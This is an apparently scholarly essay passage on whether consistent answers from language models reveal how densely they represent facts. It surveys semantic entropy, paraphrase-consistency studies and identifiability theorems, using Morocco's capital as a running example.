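Semantic entropy is designed to catch answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, it ranked a randomly chosen correct answer as more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one 79% of the time. Entropy over exact word sequences did so 69% of the time. However, semantic entropy's grouping of answers by meaning can be too fine. When Llama 2 gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the method treated the answer as uncertain.

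Later work has mostly either changed how answers are grouped or reduced the computation needed to generate many answers and compare them in pairs. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses Bayesian statistics to make the estimate with less computation. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) groups answers with a model that maps sentences from many languages into one space, a technique that would also suit translated questions. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) starts from a single claim and sorts 25 new answers by whether they support it, contradict it or do neither. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) argues that semantic entropy is unreliable by itself, because small disturbances to a model can greatly change the probabilities.

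Semantic entropy in its original form measures how much a model's answers vary when the same wording is repeated. If a model always answered "Rabat" to one wording of a question and "Casablanca" to another, the semantic entropy would be zero for both. To measure consistency across wordings, a researcher has to apply the same formula to answers from all of them. Farquhar and colleagues suggest extending the method by rephrasing questions.

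Some authors use such scores to draw conclusions about a model's internals. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* takes incompatible answers to one question as a sign that the model lacks "a stable underlying semantic belief". This reverses the inference about Morocco, since it reasons from disagreement between answers to the absence of something inside the model.

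### How consistent models have been

Elazar and colleagues tested BERT-type models, which fill in a blank in a sentence. They restricted each model to a list of plausible answers, which should make consistency easier, yet the best model reached a pairwise agreement of only 61.1%. Its answer for the birthplace of the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw was Amsterdam, Madagascar or Luxembourg, depending on the template. Agreement varied widely between relations, at 92% for capitals and 44% for owners. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) extended the method to other languages, and *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) revised the set of questions.

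Ohmer and colleagues tested a chatbot, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, instead of using fill-in-the-blank prompts. They asked it paraphrased versions of each question, and also asked each question twice in exactly the same words. Because the model chose its words partly at random, the repeats show how much its answers vary without any rewording. On questions about Olympic downhill medallists, answers to the repeated questions agreed 88.9% of the time, while answers to the paraphrases agreed only 61.5% of the time. For example, the model answered Brigitte Oertli to one wording of a question about the 1988 Games and Karin Dedler to another.

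A difference in accuracy also limits how consistent a model can be. If it answers 80% of questions correctly in English and 60% in German, at least 20% of its answers must differ, so consistency cannot exceed 80%. Ohmer and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was less consistent than its accuracy allowed on every task they compared.

More recently, Campese and Lauriola measured consistency in eleven open-weight models with 3.8 to 235 billion parameters. They used a separate model to turn each answer into a vector, then scored consistency as the average similarity between answers. In English, the scores ranged from 44.0 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 to 57.3 for Apertus 70B. These scores are useful mainly for comparing models. They are not percentages of matching answers, since even "Rabat" and "Casablanca" would have some similarity.

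More capable models were not always more consistent. The 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 was more accurate in English than the 80-billion-parameter version (47.0% versus 39.3%), but its consistency score was lower (55.0 versus 57.2). Across all eleven models, the correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.644 in English and 0.393 for all languages combined. Campese and Lauriola also found that the Qwen3 models answered many questions correctly in some of nine wordings but not in others.

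However, the questions in this study were hard, and no model answered even half of them correctly, so the results are weak evidence of how models handle a fact as familiar as Morocco's capital. The study also left out closed models, for which outsiders depend most on behavioural probing.

### What can make answers agree

A model may answer consistently because it has a default answer. Elazar and colleagues included an artificial baseline that always gives the most common answer for a relation. It is 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate, and it contains no information about any particular country or person. Training can move a real model toward this behavior. When they trained BERT for consistency alone, its consistency rose to 80.8% while its accuracy fell to 16.9%. A researcher can detect a default by asking the same kind of question about other subjects, or by asking questions that have a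 different correct answer.

Testing a model only on paraphrases of a claim can miss an inconsistency, because the model may also say "yes" to the claim's negation. Suppose it says "yes" to ten paraphrases of "Is Rabat the capital of Morocco?" and to ten of "Is it true that Rabat is not the capital of Morocco?" Each set on its own appears perfectly consistent, with a pairwise agreement of 1 and an entropy of 0. But the first ten answers imply that Rabat is the capital, and the other ten imply that it is not. If the researcher scores all twenty answers by what they imply, only 90 of the 190 pairs agree. Pairwise agreement falls to 0.47, slightly below the 0.5 expected from coin tosses, and entropy rises to ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, the maximum for two options.

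Elazar and colleagues cite two studies from 2020 in which real models tended to produce both facts and their negations, for instance by completing "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with the same word. By 2023, according to a study that Ohmer and colleagues cite, ChatGPT was more consistent on negations than other models but still likely to change its answer when the prompt was paraphrased.

A double "yes" does not prove that the model lacks the fact, because it might have the fact and fail to process the word "not". Asking about a false capital as well separates the two:

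| Question | Has the fact and handles "not" | Always says "yes" | Has the fact but ignores "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Rabat the capital of Morocco? | yes | yes | yes |
| Is it true that Rabat is not the capital of Morocco? | no | yes | yes |
| Is Casablanca the capital of Morocco? | no | yes | no |
| Is it true that Casablanca is not the capital of Morocco? | yes | yes | no |

A model's answers can also agree because the questions are easy. If it answers each of two wordings correctly 95% of the time, its answers must match at least 90% of the time, however it arrives at them. Ohmer and colleagues therefore left out of their consistency results a task that GPT-3.5 had almost mastered. They add that tests like theirs "primarily provide negative evidence", since a perfectly consistent model could have learned each form separately. The question about Morocco has this weakness. Researchers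 can reduce the problem by using harder questions and analyzing the wrong answers on their own, because a model is less likely to have learned the same mistake independently in two languages. GPT-3.5 was consistently less stable on questions it got wrong, which suggests that part of its overall consistency came from learning correct answers separately for each form.

However, a consistent mistake is good evidence of a shared representation only if the mistake rarely appears in writing. If web pages in English, French and German all listed Casablanca as Morocco's capital, a model could repeat the mistake in all three languages without using a shared representation. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such misconceptions from the errors that semantic entropy is meant to catch. To detect a common misconception, a researcher has to check the answer against a reliable source and then search the web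 or the training text for the same error.

Consistency can be high because the paraphrases are too much alike. One BERT model's agreement was 78.7% for pairs of ParaRel templates with the same vocabulary and grammatical structure, compared with 61.1% for all pairs. This comparison is rough because the two figures cover different sets of relations. Models that write their own reformulations may also stay close to the original, as native speakers noticed with GPT-3.5's translations. When Ohmer and colleagues replaced those translations with existing reference translations of the test material, consistency fell in six of seven comparisons, by up to 5.2 points. Researchers can check for this by reporting agreement separately for close and distant wordings.

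Low sampling temperature makes answers agree more often by reducing randomness. The program divides every token's score by the temperature before applying the softmax, so a lower temperature gives the top-scoring token a higher probability. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model gives "Rabat" a probability of 60% and "Casablanca" 40%. Two sampled answers then match 52% of the time. At a temperature of 0.2, which Ohmer and colleagues used, the probability of "Rabat" rises to 88%, and two answers match 79% of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "Rabat" approaches 100%, although the model's scores for the two cities have not changed. Sampling many answers at a temperature of 1 shows how close those scores are, as does reading the output distribution where a service provides it.

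Developers can also create agreement during post-training, the further training that turns a model of raw text into an assistant. A model that has learned to answer every medical question with advice to see a doctor will be very consistent on medicine. In *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025) tested Pythia 7B and Dolly 7B, a version of Pythia further trained to follow instructions, on deciding which of four kinds of causal claim a scientific sentence makes. The extra training made the model more decided, lowering the average entropy of its output distribution over the four options from 1.32 to 0.91 nats, but accuracy stayed at about 25%, the level of random guessing. Researchers can also compare other open-weight models before and after post-training. With a closed model, they can ask about an invented country and see whether the same reply comes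 back.

Several causes can produce the same pattern of consistent answers. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues found that between 60% and 75% of questions, depending on the model, received mostly the same wrong answer across paraphrases. They attribute this to ambiguous sentences, many of which contained hedges such as "may influence". But a model that defaults to one label would produce similar results. One that labelled every sentence "correlational" would be consistently wrong on 66% of the questions in their original data. Testing models on clear sentences of all four types would distinguish the explanations, because errors caused by a default would persist and errors caused by ambiguity should not.

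### What can make answers disagree

A model that has the information may still give inconsistent answers if the question is ambiguous. Bolivia's constitutional capital is Sucre, but its government sits in La Paz, so a model that answers Sucre to one wording and La Paz to another may be responding to a real difference between the wordings. Researchers can check for ambiguity by putting the same questions to people who know the subject. If those people also disagree, the researchers need to specify which kind of capital they mean.

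Format can affect answers even when the content stays the same. Campese and Lauriola cite research showing that the order of options in multiple-choice questions strongly influenced the results. The language of the instruction can also affect answers. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, Ohmer and colleagues translated only the instruction into German, and GPT-3.5's answers agreed with its original ones 57.9% of the time. When they translated only the two sentences and left the instruction in English, agreement was 88.5%. Most of the inconsistency therefore came from how the model processed the instruction. Researchers can locate the source of a disagreement by changing one element at a time, as Ohmer and colleagues did, and can test whether a model favours a position by shuffling the options.

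Some disagreement comes only from random sampling. A rough estimate of the effect of wording is the disagreement across different wordings minus the disagreement when the same wording is repeated. For the downhill medallists, this is about 27 points.

### Consistency as "memory strength"

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, go a step further and use agreement across paraphrases to measure how strongly a model remembers something. They had ChatGPT write seven paraphrases of each question, used another model to check that the paraphrases were equivalent, and grouped the answers by meaning. Their score for memory strength is the entropy of the groups with the sign reversed:

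$$S(Q) = \sum_c \frac{n_c}{n} \ln \frac{n_c}{n}$$

The highest possible score is 0. If six of seven answers agree, the score is −0.41, below the −0.25 cutoff for "high" memory strength, so only questions whose answers all agree are rated "high". The ten answers about Morocco would score −0.64.

They then gave each model a sentence that contradicted its earlier answer and let it choose between that answer, the new one and "uncertain". GPT-4 kept its earlier answer on 50% of a set of questions drawn from Google searches. Each model kept its earlier answer more often when memory strength was higher. The score therefore predicts behaviour beyond the answers used to calculate it, which counts in its favour.

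How firmly a model keeps to an answer seems to depend on its training and on the prompt, as well as on any information it has stored. Claude 3.5 had a high average score, yet on the same set it kept its earlier answer only 2% of the time and chose "uncertain" 42% of the time. Llama 3.2 3B had the lowest average score but kept its answer 26% of the time, more often than any model except GPT-4. When Li and colleagues merely repeated the contradicting sentence, the rate at which GPT-4 kept its answer fell from 50% to 20%.

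Li and colleagues justify the label with the intuition that a model with a weak memory will often change its answer when the wording changes, while one with a strong memory will not. Reading the score as a measure of memory assumes that nothing else produced the agreement, but a default answer, a stock reply or a temperature near zero can also produce the maximum score of 0. Even if memory alone produced the agreement, a strong memory need not be a dense one, since a single internal route can be enough for all seven answers.

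## Can outputs fix the internal representation in principle?

Suppose someone could put every possible question to Model A and record the exact probability of every possible next token. Apart from response times, behavioural probing can reveal nothing more than this record. Whether the record would determine the model's hidden states, and up to which transformations, is a question of identifiability. Observable outputs do determine some internal quantities, but not activation density.

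### Two networks with the same answers

The simplest network with a hidden layer multiplies an input *x* by a matrix *W*₁ to get a hidden vector *h*, and multiplies *h* by a second matrix *W*₂ to get the scores *y*:

$$h = W_1x, \qquad y = W_2h = W_2W_1x$$

To build a second network, take any invertible matrix *Q*, replace *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and replace *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹. The hidden vector is now *Qh*, but the scores stay the same because *Q*⁻¹ cancels *Q*:

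$$(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)x = W_2W_1x$$

One possible choice is

$$Q = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&1&-1&-1\\1&-1&1&-1\\1&-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix is orthogonal, meaning that it preserves all lengths and angles. Orthogonal matrices include rotations and mirror images, and "rotation" here means either one.

Suppose the question about Morocco's capital gives the first network the hidden vector (10, 0, 0, 0), and *W*₂ has the weights (0.6, 0.2, 0, 0) for "Rabat" and (0.2, 0.6, 0, 0) for "Casablanca". The scores are 6 and 2. In the second network, the hidden vector is (5, 5, 5, 5), and the weights are (0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2) for "Rabat" and (0.4, 0.4, −0.2, −0.2) for "Casablanca", so the scores are again 6 and 2. But the activation density is the lowest possible in the first network and the highest possible in the second.

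The matrices cancel whatever *x* is, so nobody can tell the two networks apart by asking more questions, even if they see the full output distribution. Comparing two concepts doesn't help either. Suppose a question about Burkina Faso gives the first network the hidden vector (5,5,5,5). This *Q* is its own inverse, so the second network's vector for Burkina Faso is (10,0,0,0). The first network therefore represents Burkina Faso more densely than Morocco, and the second represents Morocco more densely, even though they answer every question identically.

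Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived a formula for all the pairs of matrices that solve a given task in a network of this kind. Most of these solutions leave the hidden vectors almost unconstrained. To illustrate this, they trained a network to place items in a hierarchy and chose a solution in which the items' hidden vectors form the shape of an elephant. They also took a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits and adjusted its hidden activations on 1,024 training images until the activations together resembled a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image.

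### Rotating the hidden states of a transformer

The hidden states between a transformer's layers can also be rotated without changing the outputs. The layers contain nonlinear functions that act on individual coordinates, and rotating the input to such a function does not generally just rotate its output. But each component of a layer (attention or the small network) first multiplies the hidden state by an input matrix, then applies its nonlinear functions, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the hidden state. To rotate the whole model, one applies *Q* to the table of token vectors and to every output matrix, and *Q*⁻¹ in every input matrix and in the final matrix *U*. The nonlinear functions then receive exactly the same numbers as before.

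The remaining obstacle is normalisation, which rescales the hidden state before each component. Llama and many other models use a version called RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the square root of the average of its squared coordinates. *SliceGPT* (2024), a paper on shrinking language models, relies on the fact that rotating a vector before RMSNorm gives the same result as rotating it afterwards. For example, the matrix above turns (10,0,0,0) into (5,5,5,5), which RMSNorm turns into (1,1,1,1). Applying RMSNorm first gives (2,0,0,0), which the matrix also turns into (1,1,1,1).

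This requires some conditions. *QuaRot* (2024) assumes that normalisation comes before each component, not after it. RMSNorm also usually multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, which would interfere with the rotation, so one first has to merge these scales into the next matrix. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves step by step that the attention mechanism's internal scores stay the same.

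An older form of normalisation, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. This turns (5,5,5,5) into (0,0,0,0) and (10,0,0,0) into (7.5, −2.5, −2.5, −2.5) before rescaling. Rotation fails here because LayerNorm treats the direction in which all coordinates are equal differently from every other direction. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how SliceGPT solves this by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices and using RMSNorm for the rest. The rewritten model has the same outputs as the original, and rotation then works.

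*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) examines the same symmetry in studying how much of a closed model an attacker can copy through its public interface. Without normalisation, any invertible matrix can transform the hidden states without changing the outputs. With normalisation, the matrix must be orthogonal, but this still makes full recovery impossible.

Engineers already use rotations to change activation density. QuaRot spreads out the few very large coordinates in a model's hidden states, which makes it easier to store each number in four bits. *La RoSA* (2025) rotates hidden states and then sets some of their coordinates to zero to save computation. The rotation itself does not change the outputs, though rounding numbers or setting them to zero can.

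Rotation does not change some of the other kinds of density. It preserves distances between hidden states, and therefore neighbourhood density. If a dictionary of feature directions rotates with the hidden states, the same features are active with the same strengths. The argument requires other transformations for these kinds.

### What identical output distributions guarantee

Outputs do place a limit on how much the last layer's representation can vary. Write *f(x)* for the vector that the model multiplies by *U* after reading the text *x*, and *g(y)* for the column of *U* that belongs to token *y*. The score of a token is the dot product of the two, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, *p(y | x)*. Comparing each token with a fixed reference token *y*₀ cancels the denominator in softmax:

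$$\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y_0 \mid x)} = f(x)\cdot\big(g(y) - g(y_0)\big)$$

This is a linear equation in the coordinates of *f(x)*. If *f(x)* has *M* coordinates, then *M* suitable tokens give *M* equations, which would determine *f(x)* for someone who knew the token vectors. An outsider doesn't know them. But suppose that a second model, with vectors *f′* and *g′*, gives the same probabilities for every text and token. The left sides of its equations are then the same. Let the columns of *L* and *L′* be the differences *g(y)* − *g(y₀)* in each model for the same *M* tokens. Then

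$$L^{\top}f(x) = L'^{\top}f'(x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad f(x) = A\,f'(x) \quad\text{with}\quad A = (L^{\top})^{-1}L'^{\top}$$

Because the matrix *A* is the same for every text, the final vectors of two models with identical output distributions differ only by one invertible linear map. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) call this result linear identifiability in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* and credit it to several earlier papers.

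The theorem requires final vectors to have the same number of coordinates, *M*, in both models. It also requires a diversity condition, which ensures that the matrices are invertible. There must be *M* tokens whose vectors, after subtracting the reference token's vector, are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The same must be true of the final vectors of *M* texts, after subtracting that of a reference text. Nielsen and colleagues think this condition is easy to satisfy in a model like GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer coordinates.

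*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) removed both requirements. Without them, the outputs fix only the part of the final vector *f(x)* that affects them, up to a linear map. For example, if the token differences all lie in a plane within a three-dimensional space, the part of *f(x)* perpendicular to the plane has no effect on any probability ratio, so it can vary in any way, even nonlinearly, without changing the outputs.

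A linear map preserves some useful properties. If a linear probe can read some information from *f(x)*, another linear probe can read it equally well from *f′(x)*. Suppose a linear classifier can use a text's final vector to predict how a model would answer an appended question, such as "Is the text written in English?". Marconato and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the directions involved, such a classifier then exists for every model with the same output distribution.

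However, linear maps do not always preserve activation density, because they can stretch some directions more than others. One can do this in a real model, without changing any score, by multiplying one of the learned scales in the last RMSNorm by 10 and dividing the matching row of *U* by 10. Suppose a final vector has two neighbours, one that differs from it by 1 in the stretched coordinate and another that differs by 2 in some other coordinate. After the change, the first neighbour is at a distance of 10 and the second is still at 2, so the second is now closer.

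The theorem also assumes much better data than an outsider has. Model A returns only text, so its user would have to estimate each probability by sampling. If "Rabat" has a probability of 98%, more than 100,000 other tokens may share the remaining 2%, and the equations require accurate probability ratios for many of them. Even with perfect data, the theorem covers only the last layer. Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability for earlier layers as an open problem.

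### Paraphrases that force a linear relation

Marconato and colleagues also prove a result about paraphrases within a single model, which is close to the inference about Morocco. They compare the question "Is the text written in English?", answered "yes" or "no", with a version that asks for "A" if it is English and "B" if it is not. They count the two questions as paraphrases for a model if there is a constant β such that, for every preceding text *s*,

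$$\log\frac{p(\text{yes} \mid s, q_1)}{p(\text{no} \mid s, q_1)} = \beta\,\log\frac{p(\text{A} \mid s, q_2)}{p(\text{B} \mid s, q_2)}$$

Here *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the two questions. With β = 0.5, a text that gets "yes" with 90% probability must get "A" with 98.8%, and one that gets "yes" with 30% must get "A" with 15.5%. (These percentages exclude all other answers.) If the condition holds and the final vectors cover the relevant directions, an invertible linear map connects the final vectors after *q*₁ with those after *q*₂.

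This is a real but small step from behaviour to hidden states. The map applies only to the directions that distinguish the possible answers. With two answers there is one such direction, from "no" to "yes" for the first question and from "B" to "A" for the second, so for each text the theorem relates one number from each vector. In Llama 3.1 405B, that would leave 16,383 dimensions of each final vector unconstrained. With 200 city names as possible answers, the theorem would cover at most 199 dimensions.

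The condition is also much stricter than the usual consistency test, because it covers every text that could come before the question and requires the probabilities to vary together in an exact way. If a model answers "Rabat" to ten wordings of a question, this shows only that the same token ranked first all ten times.

### When the outputs are only nearly identical

No two separately trained models have exactly the same output distribution. Researchers often measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical:

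$$D(p, p') = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p'(y \mid x)}$$

Averaging this divergence over texts gives a single number for two models. Nielsen and colleagues prove that a small average does not guarantee that the models have nearly the same representation up to a linear map. For any positive threshold, however small, there are two models whose average divergence is below it but whose final vectors are far from any linear relation.

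Their proof permutes the token vectors. A version with four cities in two dimensions shows how it works:

| Direction of the token vector | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | Rabat | Rabat |
| 90° | Casablanca | Tunis |
| 180° | Tunis | Casablanca |
| 270° | Algiers | Algiers |

Let all the token vectors have the same length ρ, and let each question's final vector have length 1 and point in the direction of its answer. Both models then always give the right answer the highest probability, but they rank the wrong answers differently. For the question about Morocco, "Casablanca" is more probable than "Tunis" in the first model and less probable in the second.

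If ρ = 3, "Rabat" has a probability of 91% in both models and the divergence is 0.13. If ρ = 12, "Rabat" has 99.999%, so the models disagree only about probabilities close to zero, and the divergence falls to 0.00007. Raising ρ lengthens the token vectors but leaves the final vectors unchanged, and no linear map connects the two models' sets of final vectors. The vectors for Rabat and Tunis point in opposite directions in the first model, and any linear map would keep them opposite, but they are at right angles in the second.

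In a simulation, Nielsen and colleagues increased the length of the token vectors from 3 to 18. The divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while a standard measure of how well a linear map connects the models' representations stayed close to zero.

We can therefore learn little about a confident model's geometry from its answers. In the equations above, this information comes from the ratios between probabilities, including those of wrong answers. When "Rabat" has nearly all the probability, the ratios among the remaining probabilities still exist, but they hardly affect what the model writes. A user who sees "Rabat" ten times out of ten has learned little about the probabilities that would distinguish the two models in the table.

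Nielsen and colleagues then define a stricter distance that does guarantee similar representations. It compares logarithms of probabilities, so a token that falls from one in a million to one in a billion counts as a large change. Its main part is

$$\max_y \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}_x\!\left[\frac{\log p(y \mid x)}{\psi_y} - \frac{\log p'(y \mid x)}{\psi'_y}\right]}$$

where ψ<sub>*y*</sub> measures how much the log-ratio between token *y* and the reference token varies across texts in the first model, and ψ′<sub>*y*</sub> does the same for the second. Taking the maximum means that a single badly matched token can make the whole distance large. The full definition adds similar terms, including ones that exchange the roles of texts and tokens. In the simulation, this distance stayed near 1.32 while the KL divergence almost vanished.

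If this distance is at most ε, then the dissimilarity between the two representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2*M*ε. This bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2*M*), which is 0.25 for two coordinates but about 0.00003 for the 16,384 of Llama 3.1 405B. Nielsen and colleagues point out that their bound isn't tight, so a better theorem may require less precision. For now, applying the bound to a large model would take extremely precise log-probabilities for almost every token, which no ordinary set of questions provides.

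### Whether robustness narrows the possibilities

Someone defending the inference could reply that it depends on how stable the answers are, as well as on the answers themselves. Perhaps only certain representations allow a model to keep giving the same answer when the input changes. Braun and colleagues tested a version of this idea in two-layer linear networks, where they could calculate the effect of random noise exactly.

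If every coordinate of the input receives independent noise with an average of zero and a variance of σ², the expected error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\|W_2W_1\|^2 + c$$

where the double bars with the exponent stand for the sum of all squared entries and *c* does not depend on the noise. The two matrices appear only as the product *W*₂*W*₁, which is the same for all networks that compute the same function. Input noise therefore affects all of them equally, whatever their hidden vectors look like. Braun and colleagues found that good performance on new data doesn't constrain the hidden vectors either.

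The result is different if the noise affects the weights. With suitably scaled noise in both matrices, the expected error is

$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\|W_1X\|^2 + \|W_2\|^2 + c\right)$$

where *X* contains the *P* training inputs, so that *W*₁*X* contains their hidden vectors, and *c* is another constant. The hidden vectors and the weights of the second matrix now count separately, and the error is lowest when the sum of their squared sizes is as small as possible.

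Two networks can respond identically to a change in input but differently to a change in a weight. For example, take two networks with one number per layer, one with weights of 1 and 1 and the other with weights of 10 and 0.1. With an input of 1, both output 1. If the input rises by 0.1, both outputs rise to 1.1. If instead each network's second weight rises by 0.1, the first network's output rises to 1.1 and the other's doubles to 2.

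Braun and colleagues prove that the solutions most robust to weight noise all have the same pairwise similarities between hidden vectors, and that the training data determine these similarities. The hidden vectors can still rotate. Robustness to weight noise would therefore determine neighbourhood density for the training inputs but not activation density. A user who rewords a question changes the input, not the weights. Consistency across wordings therefore corresponds to robustness to input changes, which does not determine the representation.

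The correspondence is loose, however. Random noise shifts every coordinate a little and averages out. A paraphrase replaces some tokens and may change the length of the text, and there is no reason to expect these changes to average out. A German translation may share only the name of a country with the English original. Linear networks are also a limited model of a transformer because they have no attention, and a given change to the input always has the same effect on the output, whatever the rest of the input is. In a language model, the effect of replacing "capital" with "largest city" depends on the country.

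Braun and colleagues tested part of the linear result in nonlinear networks with 1,024 hidden neurons, trained on images of digits. They modified the networks without changing their outputs on the data, for example by adding neurons with no outgoing connections. Input noise harmed only the networks whose extra weights responded to directions absent from the training images. Weight noise harmed most of the enlarged networks more than the originals. These findings support the linear result, but the networks are far simpler than a language model.

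Consistent answers need not come from similar hidden states. Suppose that the first coordinate of a hidden vector carries the capital, the second carries the language of the question, and *W*₂ gives the second coordinate a weight of zero. The English and German questions then get the same answer, however far apart their hidden vectors are. Another network could give the same answers but discard the language in *W*₁, so that the two vectors coincide. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves the general point with information theory. If two representations contain the same information about the input, they contain the same information about every answer that depends only on the input. The reverse is false, because one representation may keep details that the answer doesn't require.

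Braun and colleagues also duplicated neurons and halved the outgoing weights of both copies, a change which shows that outputs do not determine how redundant a network is. In the earlier example, where "Casablanca" has a score of 2, this would turn a single route that adds 6 to the score of "Rabat" into two routes that add 3 each, without changing any output. Removing the single route would change the answer to "Casablanca", but removing one of the two copies would leave it as "Rabat".

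Each sense of "dense" that describes a network can therefore change while the outputs stay the same:

| Sense of "dense" | A change that preserves every output | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Activation density | Rotating all hidden states | Can go from the lowest possible value to the highest |
| Feature density | Adding neurons with no outgoing connections | More features can be active inside that layer |
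| Neighbourhood density | Stretching a coordinate of the final vectors and shrinking the matching weights | Can change which items are closest |
| Redundancy | Duplicating neurons and halving their outgoing weights | Adds a route to the same answer |

### What outputs do reveal

Some facts about a model's internals follow from its outputs. The clearest example is the number of coordinates in its hidden states. Every list of token scores is a weighted sum of the rows of *U*, and *U* has one row per coordinate. If each hidden state were a single number and *U* were the single row (2, 1, −1), the scores for every prompt would be a multiple of (2, 1, −1). In Llama 3.1 405B, each list has about 128,000 scores, but at most 16,384 lists can be linearly independent because the hidden states have 16,384 coordinates.

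An outsider can measure the size of a model's hidden state by collecting its lists of scores for more prompts than the state could plausibly have coordinates, then counting how many lists are linearly independent. If a service returns log-probabilities instead of scores, subtracting one token's value from all the others removes the difference between the two. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* used this approach on closed models and found that two of OpenAI's older ones, ada and babbage, had hidden states of 1,024 and 2,048 numbers. Marconato and colleagues prove more generally that all models with the same output distribution use the same number of dimensions to produce it, even if some have spare coordinates. But this number describes the whole model, so it doesn't show how densely the model represents Morocco or any other subject.

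Behaviour can also reveal what a system has learned about its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General Agents Contain World Models*, consider an agent that reliably achieves complicated goals in an environment with a finite number of states. To estimate how likely an action is to lead to a particular state, a researcher offers the agent a choice between two goals that start with different moves. One goal is for the action to lead to that state at most *r* times in *n* attempts, and the other is for it to do so more than *r* times. A capable agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. If *n* is 100 and the agent's choice switches when *r* is about 30, the probability is about 30%. Repeating this for other actions and states recovers a model of the environment from the agent's choices alone.

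The recovered model consists of probabilities, not hidden states. If the agent is a neural network, rotating its hidden states would leave its choices, and so the recovered probabilities, unchanged. The theorem therefore concerns what an agent has learned, not how the agent stores it. Likewise, consistent answers about Morocco can be good evidence that a model has information about the country's capital, but the claim that the representation is dense is about how the model stores that information.

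### Anderson's argument about mental images

Psychologists had a similar dispute in the 1970s. Shepard and Metzler, in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects* (1971), asked people whether two drawings showed the same object from different angles. People took longer to answer when the angle between the two views was larger. Some psychologists concluded that people turn a picture-like image in their heads. Others thought the mind stores descriptions in a language-like form.

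John Anderson, in *Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978), argued that behaviour alone could not settle this. A psychological theory combines a representation with processes that operate on it, and only the combination makes predictions. Suppose that a theory has a process *E* that encodes what a person sees, a process *T* that transforms the result and a process *D* that turns it into a response. If a function *F* translates every picture into a description without losing anything, a rival theory can use

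$$E^* = F\,E, \qquad T^* = F\,T\,F^{-1}, \qquad D^* = D\,F^{-1}$$

Read from right to left, the rival theory's operations encode the scene as a description, translate the description back into a picture, transform the picture, and translate the result into a description again. The translations cancel, so both theories predict the same response to everything. Rotating a network is a special case in which *F* is multiplication by *Q*.

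Critics replied that the rival theory is needlessly complicated. Hayes-Roth, in *Distinguishing Theories of Representation* (1979), and Pylyshyn, in *Validating Computational Models* (1979), disputed that such mimicry makes theories of representation indistinguishable. For example, a process that translates back and forth should take more steps, so response times could be evidence against it. Anderson accepted that simplicity and efficiency could favour one theory, and that physiological evidence might decide the question.

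The objection about complexity works less well for neural networks than for people. A rotated transformer performs no extra translation, because the rotation is built into matrices the model already multiplies by. It has the same number of weights and layers as the original and should take just as long to answer. Researchers can also inspect the hidden states of an open-weight model, much as they use physiological evidence in people, but then they are no longer relying on behaviour alone.

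### What training favours

The best reply to the rotation argument is that developers train their models, and training may reliably find a particular kind of network among all those with the same outputs. A link between consistent answers and dense representations could then hold in every model people use, even though one could construct an exception.

Evidence suggests that training favours some solutions over others. When Braun and colleagues trained a digit classifier from small initial weights, the similarities between its hidden activations reflected the classes of the images, although many other arrangements would have given the same outputs. They note that their results fit the view that gradient descent, the standard training method, tends towards solutions with special properties, such as small weights. Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks of different widths on an artificial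 classification task, up to 20 times for each width. The wider networks had more similar representations, and their output distributions were closer together by the stricter distance.

Marconato and colleagues find a further sign of this. In many language models, the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Identical outputs guarantee this only within the directions that affect the outputs. In any remaining directions, the vectors could be badly distorted without changing any probability. Yet researchers keep finding the parallel lines when they plot the whole vectors. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the models may happen to satisfy the diversity condition, or that the training method or architecture may make such solutions more likely.

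Training can favour particular coordinates. QuaRot is useful largely because trained models have a few unusually large coordinates, which randomly rotated hidden states would rarely have. Adam, a common training algorithm, probably contributes to this because it adjusts the step size for each weight separately, which makes its updates depend on the choice of coordinates. Activation density in a trained model is therefore not purely arbitrary, even though the outputs don't fix it.

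But training does not always produce the same internal representation. Nielsen and colleagues twice trained an image classifier whose final vectors had only two coordinates. In one version, the images of trucks lay between those of automobiles and ships, and in the other, between those of automobiles and horses. The two versions performed about equally well, with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18. However, their output distributions were not especially close, and two coordinates leave little room to separate ten classes, so such differences may be less common in large models.

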